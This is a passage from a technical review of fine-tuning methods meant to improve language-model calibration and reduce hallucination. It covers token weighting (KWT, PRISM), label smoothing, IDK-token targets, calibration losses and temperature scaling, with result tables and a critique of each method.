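All the IDK tokens are in answers to questions with no right answers, so familiarity weights reduce the influence of unfamiliar facts and of the training to flag them by the same factor of six. At the end of each answer, the model must either write the IDK token or stop. If it couldn't distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, it would minimize the loss on HaluEval by flagging 48% of answers under uniform weights, 19% under familiarity weights and 65% under reversed weights. If it could distinguish them perfectly, the weights would cancel, as context-only weights do. Real models can distinguish them only partly, so familiarity weights should make them less likely to flag an answer.

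The researchers combine accuracy and flagging in one score. Let $A$ and $C$ be the shares of all answers that are right with and without a flag, and $B$ the share that are wrong with a flag. The score is

$$\int_0^1 (C+\alpha B)(C-\alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

The $\alpha B$ term gives partial credit for flagging wrong answers, and the $\alpha A$ term penalises flagging right ones.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The index $d'$, from signal detection theory, measures how well the flags separate wrong answers from right ones. It is the difference between the two flagging rates after each is converted to a quantile of the normal distribution. If a model has the same information and only changes how readily it flags, $d'$ should stay roughly constant.

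| Test and weights | Combined score | Right answers flagged | Flags that were on wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, familiarity | 11.3 | 11.4% | 92.1% | 56% | 1.36 |
| HaluEval, uniform | 9.9 | 22.3% | 88.1% | 74% | 1.40 |
| HaluEval, reversed | 9.2 | 25.5% | 87.1% | 77% | 1.41 |
| MedQA, familiarity | 4.3 | 21.6% | 91.2% | 51% | 0.81 |
| MedQA, uniform | 2.6 | 41.8% | 86.5% | 69% | 0.70 |
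| MedQA, reversed | 2.1 | 45.9% | 86.5% | 74% | 0.76 |
| SciQ, familiarity | 38.1 | 3.7% | 78.3% | 22% | 1.02 |
| SciQ, uniform | 38.1 | 8.0% | 71.9% | 38% | 1.11 |
| SciQ, reversed | 33.9 | 11.1% | 70.3% | 45% | 1.10 |

The researchers conclude that familiarity weights best balance accuracy and well-calibrated uncertainty. They also write in their discussion that extra weight on unfamiliar questions modestly improves the combined score, but the table shows no such improvement.

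The last two columns, however, suggest that the weights changed how readily the model flagged its answers and had little effect on its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability was slightly higher with familiarity weights on MedQA and slightly lower on the other two sets. Per thousand HaluEval questions, the model flagged about 35 fewer right answers with familiarity weights than with uniform weights, but also about 130 fewer wrong ones. Which version is better depends on how much harm needless flags and missed errors each do. Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern on HaluEval, flagging about 40% of wrong answers with familiarity weights, 64% with uniform weights and 71% with reversed weights.

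Most of KWT's advantage over R-Tuning in needless flags also came from how it chooses which questions to mark, rather than from the weights. KWT samples five answers to each question and marks the question only if none is right. On HaluEval, the rate of needless flags was 50.2% for R-Tuning, 22.3% for KWT with uniform weights and 11.4% for KWT with familiarity weights, so the marking method accounted for about 28 of the 39 points.

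A more informative version of KWT would give the answer a weight of 1/6 and the IDK token after it a weight of 1. That would limit training on unfamiliar facts without making the model less likely to flag them. The paper doesn't test this version, and it doesn't report ECE.

### Why lucky guesses count as knowledge

The knowledge score depends on whether the model's guesses match the training answer, so two facts that the model knows equally little about can get different scores. Suppose again that the model can't tell a group of painters apart, and that both its guesses and the true birthplaces are Paris 60% of the time, Lyon 30% and Nice 10%. A painter from Paris then gets an average weight of 0.67, one from Lyon 0.42 and one from Nice 0.25. With these weights, the probability for Paris that minimizes the training loss rises from 0.60 to 0.73.

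KWT's weight is therefore close to PriFT-prob's, which would raise the probability of "Paris" to 0.78. KWT sharpens the distribution less because it estimates the frozen model's probability by sampling and keeps the weight at or above 1/6.

The IDK labels have the same problem. All five of the model's guesses are wrong for 59% of the painters from Nice but only 1% of those from Paris. Overall, only 12% of these painters get the IDK token, although the model knows none of their birthplaces. The model may then learn to treat uncommon answers as doubtful and common ones as safe. The R-Tuning variant compares the model's guesses with one another, so it would give all these painters similar scores.

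### PRISM and weights based on evidence

PRISM acts on individual fact tokens, whereas KaFT and KWT weight whole answers. Its scores depend on how well a claim is supported rather than on whether the model knows it. Xu and colleagues extracted about 3.3 million small factual claims from 265,568 answers that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had written to real user prompts. Each sentence has a risk score between 0 and 1, which is high if its claims have little support. If a sentence relies directly on a riskier earlier one, it takes on the earlier sentence's score.

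PRISM keeps the standard loss on every answer token and adds a penalty for high confidence in risky fact tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl(-\log(1-p_t)\bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of fact tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu and colleagues call this added term a complement loss. The factor $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score $r$ if the token belongs to a factual claim and passes two tests, which they call gates. Otherwise it is zero.

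The preference gate requires the target to be the model's most likely token. The consistency gate requires it to stay the most likely token if its probability were multiplied by $1-r$ and the other tokens shared the rest in proportion. With $q$ as the probability of the strongest rival, this means

$$p(1-r) \ge q\,\frac{1-p(1-r)}{1-p}$$

| Target $p$ | Strongest rival $q$ | Risk $r$ | Result | Penalty factor $\alpha$ |
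|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.4 | Fails the preference gate | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.4 | Passes both | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5 | Fails the consistency gate | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.8 | Passes both | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.9 | Fails the consistency gate | 0 |

The preference gate exempts most unfamiliar facts from the penalty. If the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.02, PRISM trains it to say "Lyon" exactly as standard SFT does, and the penalty starts only once "Lyon" is the model's first choice. The riskiest claims are also exempt, because of the consistency gate. As the risk score approaches 1, the left side of the inequality approaches zero, so a claim with no support isn't penalised. Xu and colleagues added this gate to keep the penalty from pushing the model towards a different answer, but together the two gates limit the penalty mainly to moderately risky claims that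 the model already favours.

Where the penalty does apply, it limits how confident the model can become. If a context always has the same continuation, the loss at that position is no longer lowest at a probability of 1 but at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\beta}, \qquad \beta = \lambda\, r\,\frac{N_{\text{SFT}}}{N_{\text{fact}}}$$

where $N_{\text{SFT}}$ is the number of answer tokens. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, a risk score of 0.4 and fact tokens making up a third of the answer, the limit is 0.89. If a risk score of 0.4 meant that 40% of such claims were false, a calibrated model would stop at 0.60. The penalty is in the right direction but doesn't tie confidence to the chance that a claim is true.

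### PRISM's results

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with standard SFT on the same prompts and answers. The factual average combines two sets of factual questions with a test of whether generated text agrees with a reference. The general average covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Factual, SFT | Factual, PRISM | General, SFT | General, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
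| Qwen3 4B | 74.01 | 74.49 | 75.35 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 75.73 | 73.86 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.47 | 72.91 | 47.31 | 47.97 |

PRISM's gain on Qwen3 8B may partly reflect a poor SFT run. After SFT, the 8B model had a lower factual average than the 4B model and scored 45.7 on instruction following, compared with 60.8 for the 4B model. SEAL, which trains models to use a special rejection token, reached a factual average of 75.04 on Qwen3 8B, close to PRISM's.

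Changing the strength of the penalty had an uneven effect on Qwen3 4B:

| $\lambda$ | 0 (SFT) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual average | 74.01 | 73.65 | 74.49 | 73.81 | 74.10 |
| Following instructions | 60.8 | 53.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

According to Xu and colleagues, stronger penalties improve factual performance but harm general ability. But the factual averages rise and fall without a clear trend as the penalty increases. At $\lambda$ = 0.01 the penalty is almost absent, yet the instruction-following score fell by seven points. Random variation between runs could explain that drop better than the penalty, and could also explain the 0.48-point factual gain at $\lambda$ = 0.1. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether it does.

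A version without the model-aware reallocation, which Xu and colleagues describe as factual masking alone, scored 73.84 on the factual average, slightly below SFT. If it works like the knowledge mask they define elsewhere, it removes risky fact tokens from the loss, giving them weight 0. A small drop in accuracy would then be unsurprising, because the model would still train on the words that lead up to a fact but not on the fact itself.

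None of these results measures calibration. For both sets of factual questions, Xu and colleagues put five retrieved passages in the prompt, so the model could find the answer there instead of recalling it. Their other factual test also checks agreement with a supplied text. They report neither ECE nor refusal rates, so the only evidence that PRISM reduces overconfidence is the form of its loss.

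### Calibrated models that make false statements

PRISM tries to improve factuality by reducing confidence. A result in learning theory suggests that making a model less calibrated can also make it more truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original result behind the rule of thumb about birthday facts. It ties a calibrated model's rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, call these monofacts and write the bound as

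$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{correction terms}$$

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts it has missed. If 20% of the facts in a sample appeared only once, about 20% of the next facts drawn from the same source will be new (the Good–Turing estimate). A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. False statements vastly outnumber true ones among these, and the model can't tell them apart, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

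Miscalibration has a different meaning here from ECE. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model generates statement $x$ unprompted, and $p(x)$ the statement's true frequency in the source. After sorting statements into bins by $g$, one calculates

$$\text{Mis} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{x\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(x)\right|$$

where $p(B)$ is the total true frequency of the statements in bin $B$ and $|B|$ is their number. This compares how often the model makes statements with how often the source does. It doesn't measure the model's confidence in an answer to a question.

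The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose a model matches the source by putting 80% of its probability on facts it has seen and 20% on unseen statements, and hallucinates about 20% of the time. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, its miscalibration becomes 0.10 and its hallucination rate falls to about 10%. At the extreme, a model that only repeats one true fact never hallucinates but is almost completely miscalibrated. But a split of 70% and 30% also gives a miscalibration of 0.10, and it raises the hallucination rate to 30%.

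This conflict applies to models that reproduce a source of statements. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and a model that never errs must be miscalibrated in this sense. Such a model could still answer some questions with well-calibrated confidence and say "I don't know" to the rest.

The bound also leaves much hallucination unexplained. Kalai notes in *When calibration goes awry* that the Good–Turing estimate is small for references to papers, although models are known for inventing such references. The small estimate puts the lower bound near zero, which is compatible with any rate of error.

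### Repeating examples to reduce hallucination

Miao and Kearns tested the theory by fine-tuning models on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. They varied how often each biography appeared and measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely. Hallucination increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts.

They then deliberately made the models less calibrated. In one run, 28% of the facts were monofacts. Two-thirds of the way through training, they chose 5% of the examples at random and repeated each ten times, equivalent to giving it a weight of ten. In T5-Small, a small model from 2019, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. The error rate on direct questions about a person stayed roughly level, whereas it kept falling slowly in the run without repetition.

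Miao and Kearns explain the improvement as a shift of probability towards facts the model has learned well. Most of it may come from the model writing about the repeated people more often. If 5% of the examples have ten times the usual weight, the loss is lowest when 34% of the generated biographies are about the people in those examples. Even if the model hallucinated as often as before about everyone else, perfect accuracy on the repeated people would reduce the overall hallucination rate by about a third. Miao and Kearns warn that models may become too inclined to bring up the repeated facts.

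The effect also depended on the model. In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which share a basic design with current chat models, late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both stages had little effect in any model. Even in the successful runs, repetition made the models generate more text about people they had learned about but did not improve their answers about anyone else, so it would help little when a user asks where a particular painter was born.

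## Softer training targets and added calibration terms

A token weight sets how strongly a model learns from a training token, but not how probable that token should become or which alternatives should share the remaining probability. Several methods specify both by changing the target, the distribution that the loss trains the model to match. In standard SFT, the target gives the token in the training answer a probability of 1 and every other token 0.

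### How a weight differs from a target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the target at each position as a mixture:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all the probability on the training token $y$, $\gamma$ is the trust placed in that token, and $\tilde\pi$ determines how the remaining probability is distributed. Training towards $Q$ changes the logit of each token $v$ in proportion to $Q(v) - p(v)$. They prove that multiplying the standard loss by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 gives the same gradient as setting $\gamma = w$ and $\tilde\pi$ to the model's own current prediction.

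Suppose the model gives Paris, Lyon and Nice probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training answer is Lyon. A weight of 0.2 corresponds to a target of 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08. The other 80% of the target is the model's own prediction, so it adds nothing to the gradient. As the model moves towards this target, the target shifts further towards Lyon. If the example keeps recurring, the probability of Lyon approaches 1, as it would at full weight. With a fixed target $\tilde\pi$, the model can stop once its prediction matches the target.

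The decomposition applies to one training example at a time, so DFT and EAFT fall into the same category. They still affect calibration differently, because only DFT's weight depends on the target.

TARGET-SFT, a method from Xie, Ban and colleagues, sets $\gamma$ to the training token's probability, as DFT in effect does, and takes $\tilde\pi$ from a blend of the model's predictions and a teacher's. The teacher is usually the released chat version of the model they are training.

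| Average accuracy | SFT | Probability weight alone | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.9% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4% | 38.6% | 47.7% |

The teacher removed the large drop in accuracy that the probability weight caused in medicine. These figures don't measure calibration, and a chat model can be an overconfident teacher. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation also uses this kind of target, and an earlier copy of the model supplies $\tilde\pi$.

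*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) directly compares upweighting training questions with changing their target answers. The researchers selected questions on which a signal from the model itself suggested doubt. Giving these questions more weight left hallucination at the original model's level, and the model still answered nearly everything. Replacing their answers with abstentions reduced hallucination, with about seven useful corrections for every right answer lost to an abstention. The weighting experiment used only 250 test questions, scored by string matching, and only tried raising the weights, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from lowering them.

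### Label smoothing

Label smoothing spreads a small share $\beta$ of the target evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

$$Q(v) = (1-\beta)\,\delta_y(v) + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With four possible tokens and $\beta$ = 0.1, the training token gets a target of 0.925 and the other three get 0.025 each. A model that has memorised its training answers therefore assigns them a probability of 0.925 instead of approaching 1. If it is equally confident on new questions and its top choice is right on 80% of them, its overconfidence falls from 20 percentage points to 12.5.

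Smoothing also moves the optimum away from the true probabilities. For a token that comes next 80% of the time, the best prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.025 = 0.745. This makes a model underconfident if it would have been calibrated without smoothing, so smoothing improves calibration only when the model would otherwise be overconfident.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, first compared open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, but like other comparisons with released chat models, this one can't isolate the effect of SFT. Huang et al. then fine-tuned three pretrained models on three public instruction sets, with $\beta$ at 0 or 0.1. The table gives ECE on MMLU without and with smoothing.

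| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Average ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.044, while accuracy hardly changed on average, with individual changes ranging from −0.8 to +1.1 points. ECE also fell on the two other tests, but the results for one of them, HellaSwag, appear to contain a copying error, because Mistral and Gemma have identical figures after training on Alpaca.

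The choice of training data also has a large effect on calibration. With the same loss and equal token weights, Llama's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes (first column of numbers in each cell).

It is less clear why smoothing works so well here. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\beta$ = 0.1 gives each token an extra 0.0000008. If the right letter is A, the target is about 0.9 for A and almost nothing for B, C and D, while nearly all of the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that make no sense as answers. This caps the raw probability of A at 0.9. But if confidence is computed over the four letters alone, the target for A is still above 0.999. Any improvement in this four-letter measure must come indirectly, perhaps because smoothing keeps the model's logits smaller in general.

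Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the original calibration damage to a loss of diversity in the model's internal features. They cite an upper bound on calibration error that gets looser as features become less diverse, and earlier work in which fine-tuning reduced diversity. With a looser bound, the error can be larger but isn't necessarily.

### Models for which smoothing helps less

In the Llama 3 family, smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model, helped the 3-billion model less and made little difference at 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the combination of a short hidden state and a large vocabulary. The model computes its logits from its last hidden state, and the possible size of the logits grows with the square root of that state's length. If the top logit can exceed the others by at most $G$, the highest probability the model can give any token is

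$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-G}}$$

With $G$ = 12, this is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.56 for one of 128,000. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident, in which case smoothing would have nothing to correct.

The argument shows that a limit exists but not that trained models reach it, because the sizes of the weights and hidden states also affect $G$ and can grow during training. Gemma 2 2B is an exception. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it had the highest ECE before smoothing and improved the most. The paper attributes this to a feature of Gemma 2 that squeezes logits into a fixed range, which it argues lets small models become overconfident. But squeezing the logits should by itself make a model less certain, so the exception remains poorly explained.

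### Moving probability to a refusal token

Instead of spreading the spare probability over the whole vocabulary, a target can put it on a token that means "I don't know". Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add such an IDK token and use the target

$$Q = (1-\lambda)\,\delta_y + \lambda\,\delta_{\text{IDK}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(y)}{\max_v p(v)}\right)$$

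When the training token is already the model's first choice, $\lambda$ is zero and the loss includes a penalty, $-\log(1 - p(\text{IDK}))$, to discourage needless use of the IDK token.

If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.3, and the training answer is Lyon, $\lambda$ is 0.25. The IDK token's target can't exceed 0.5 on any one example, but its average across examples can still be higher than any single answer's. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.05 and 95 other cities 0.01 each, and these are the true rates. Whenever the training answer is one of the other cities, 0.4 of the target goes to the IDK token. The token's average target therefore starts at 0.38, far higher than any city's.

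Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ an uncertainty factor, but it measures how much the model's top prediction disagrees with the target more than how uncertain the model is. If the model gives 100 possible birth years a probability of 0.01 each, $p(y)$ equals the maximum and $\lambda$ is zero, although the model is as uncertain as it can be among those years. If it gives a wrong year 0.98 and the right one 0.02, $\lambda$ is 0.49, although the model is nearly certain. Real predictions are rarely perfectly uniform, so the first case may seldom occur exactly.

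They applied this loss in continued pretraining on a billion tokens of general text, not in SFT. They then tested Mistral 7B on factual sentence completion, counting an IDK token as a refusal. Three alternatives let the model abstain without further training: setting a threshold on the first token's probability, asking the model whether its own answer is true or false, and using semantic entropy. The table shows answers per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's precision and recall. It omits the true-or-false method, which had the lowest precision of the four.

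| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | PopQA, right | PopQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Probability threshold | 41.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| IDK token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

Training with the new target did not lower the model's accuracy on TriviaQA. On PopQA, where the original model answered fewer questions correctly, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points from 35.5%. Training the same model on the same text with the ordinary loss changed its accuracy very little, so the drop came from the new target rather than the extra text.

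Comparing methods that refuse different numbers of questions can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing them at the same answer rate, because varying a threshold gives a curve of results, while a model trained to abstain gives a single point. The PopQA comparison is close to fair because all three methods keep about 20.5 right answers, and the IDK token gives the fewest wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the threshold gives fewer wrong answers than the IDK token but also far fewer right ones, so those two figures alone can't rank the methods.

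The method failed in models with 70 and 160 million parameters. These models initially gave the new token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and training unstable. In a manual check of 200 Mistral 7B responses without the right answer, 9% were on questions the original model had answered correctly. Precision and recall show that the token helps to avoid errors, but they don't measure whether its probability matches the model's chance of being wrong.

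Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to SFT in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, with a method called SEAL. According to Xu and colleagues, SEAL adds a rejection token for training targets that conflict with the model's existing knowledge. The loss combines the usual log loss with a term that discourages rejection when the model could predict the right token. At each step of generation, SEAL also uses a high probability of rejection to penalize risky continuations. A gain from SEAL may therefore come partly from how it generates text. When Xu and colleagues compared SEAL with PRISM, they kept this penalty but left out SEAL's wider search over possible responses. SEAL came close to PRISM on factual questions in that comparison.

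### Losses that reward calibration directly

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, replace log loss with one that raises entropy where the model is wrong and lowers it where the model is right. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the model's top token and $H_t$ the entropy of its prediction. $W$ is the set of positions where the top token is wrong, and $R$ the set where it is right:

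$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W} p_t \log\tanh H_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(1-p_t)\log(1-\tanh H_t)$$

The tanh function maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1. This formula uses the training answer only to check whether the top token was right. Where the top token was wrong, the loss makes the model less certain without favouring the correct token over other alternatives.

Because the two sets are averaged separately, the loss also doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens and can't distinguish its correct choices from its incorrect ones. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of about 0.68, whether the model is right 60% of the time or 90%. The loss usefully rewards a model for separating correct choices from incorrect ones, but it isn't a proper scoring rule.

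The main results fit this reading. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy as an uncertainty score after LoRA fine-tuning on CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) and TriviaQA.

| | Before | Standard SFT | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.774 |
| CoQA, Llama 2 13B | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.842 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.845 |

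The AUROC gain was clear on CoQA and negligible on TriviaQA, where the model had to recall the facts. A second measure, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, averages accuracy as the model withholds more of its least certain answers. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.883 with standard SFT to 0.925. Most of that rise probably came from higher accuracy, since AUROC barely changed. Krishnan and colleagues' third headline measure is a rank correlation between uncertainty and text quality. All three measures use the order of the uncertainty scores but not their values, so none can show that confidence matches accuracy.

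Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, address ECE itself. They start from chat models that have been through preference training, which they blame for teaching models to favour one option too strongly. Their theory defines a threshold, $A^*$, as the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A well-trained model with accuracy $A$ then has

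$$\text{ECE} \le 2\,|A^* - A|$$

A model whose accuracy is below the threshold is in the "calibratable regime" and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Above the threshold, in the "non-calibratable regime", ECE must be greater than zero. With a threshold of 60%, a model with 55% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.10, while one with 70% accuracy would have a positive ECE of up to 0.20.

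The second regime follows from the definition, so it doesn't show that accuracy and calibration conflict in practice. A model that is right 85% of the time and always assigns 85% confidence to its answer has an ordinary ECE of zero. A non-calibratable regime can exist under that measure only if something in the architecture or training prevents the model from assigning confidence this way.

For models above the threshold, Xiao and colleagues add an ECE term to the loss. They sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, calculate its accuracy in each bin, and use that accuracy as the target probability for the top option. For example, if answers with about 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, the target is 0.70. Used alone, the term drove ECE nearly to zero by making the model guess at random, with 25% accuracy, so it needs to be combined with an ordinary loss.

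They found that the ECE term made little difference below the threshold, so they left it out there. In that case, their "calibration-aware fine-tuning" is just standard log loss on the letter of the correct answer.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

Temperature scaling takes less compute. It divides all the trained model's logits by one number, $T$, which developers choose on held-out data. Kadavath and colleagues used it with chat models. If the logits of two options differ by 4, the model gives the one with the higher logit a probability of 0.98. With $T$ = 2, this falls to 0.88. Accuracy stays the same, so any training method that only lowers confidence should be compared with temperature scaling.

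Xiao and colleagues made the comparison on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on 2,000 more from the same sources, then on questions from ARC-Challenge, a source they hadn't used in training. The table shows averages over the four models. Class-wise ECE measures calibration across the probabilities of all the options, not only the top one.

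| | Accuracy | ECE | Class-wise ECE | ECE on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After preference training | 57.8% | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.8% | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Label smoothing | 60.4% | 0.150 | 0.073 | 0.086 |
| Standard loss on answers | 60.0% | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| Loss on questions and answers, plus ECE term | 77.9% | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.075 |

Temperature scaling removed more than half of the ECE and gave the lowest class-wise ECE on the familiar sources. Fine-tuning with the standard loss, with no special weights or targets, did better on ordinary ECE and on ARC, and slightly raised accuracy. This agrees with the earlier finding that a short run of SFT can correct an overconfident chat model.

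The last row is harder to interpret. Much of the accuracy gain may be specific to the training sources, because accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the familiar sources but only 2 to 8 on ARC. Xiao and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the original models. Scaling the fine-tuned models as well would show how much of their remaining calibration error a single temperature could remove, and whether the ECE term was necessary.

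Label smoothing did much worse in Xiao and colleagues' experiments than in Huang, Lu and Zeng's. Xiao and colleagues started from chat models that were already overconfident, whereas Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned pretrained models on instruction data. Huang, Lu and Zeng's results table has no temperature-scaled model, so the objection applies fully to their findings. For example, after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma 2 2B had 54% accuracy and, if it was overconfident in every bin, an average confidence of about 89%. A suitable temperature could close that average gap without retraining.

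Temperature scaling can also fail. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose $T$ by minimising log loss on general instruction answers, then tested three chat models on multiple-choice and free-form questions. Using a single temperature reduced average ECE only from 0.297 to 0.256. They point out that the tokens containing answers or facts matter most but make up a small part of ordinary text, so the best temperature for the whole text can leave the model overconfident about facts.

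Critics are right to object to equal token weights here. Fitting $T$ only on fact tokens would be a simple way to use token weights, and it couldn't harm accuracy.

Xie, Chen and colleagues train a small extra network to choose a temperature for each token from the model's last hidden state. The network's target is the training token where the model's top token is right and the uniform distribution where it is wrong. Average ECE fell to 0.134, with no change in accuracy. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, ECE was 0.226 when they trained the network with log loss, 0.149 with label smoothing and 0.125 with their own target. The gains were uneven, and Qwen 7B's ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254.

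Studies have measured better calibration at equal accuracy with label smoothing and both kinds of temperature scaling. The studies of token weighting described earlier don't report ECE, so they offer no comparable result. To compare the methods fairly, researchers could train the same model separately with each method, fit a temperature for each version on the same held-out factual questions, and report accuracy, ECE and AUROC before and after scaling. If the differences in ECE disappeared after scaling and AUROC was the same, the token weights would have changed only the model's general level of confidence.
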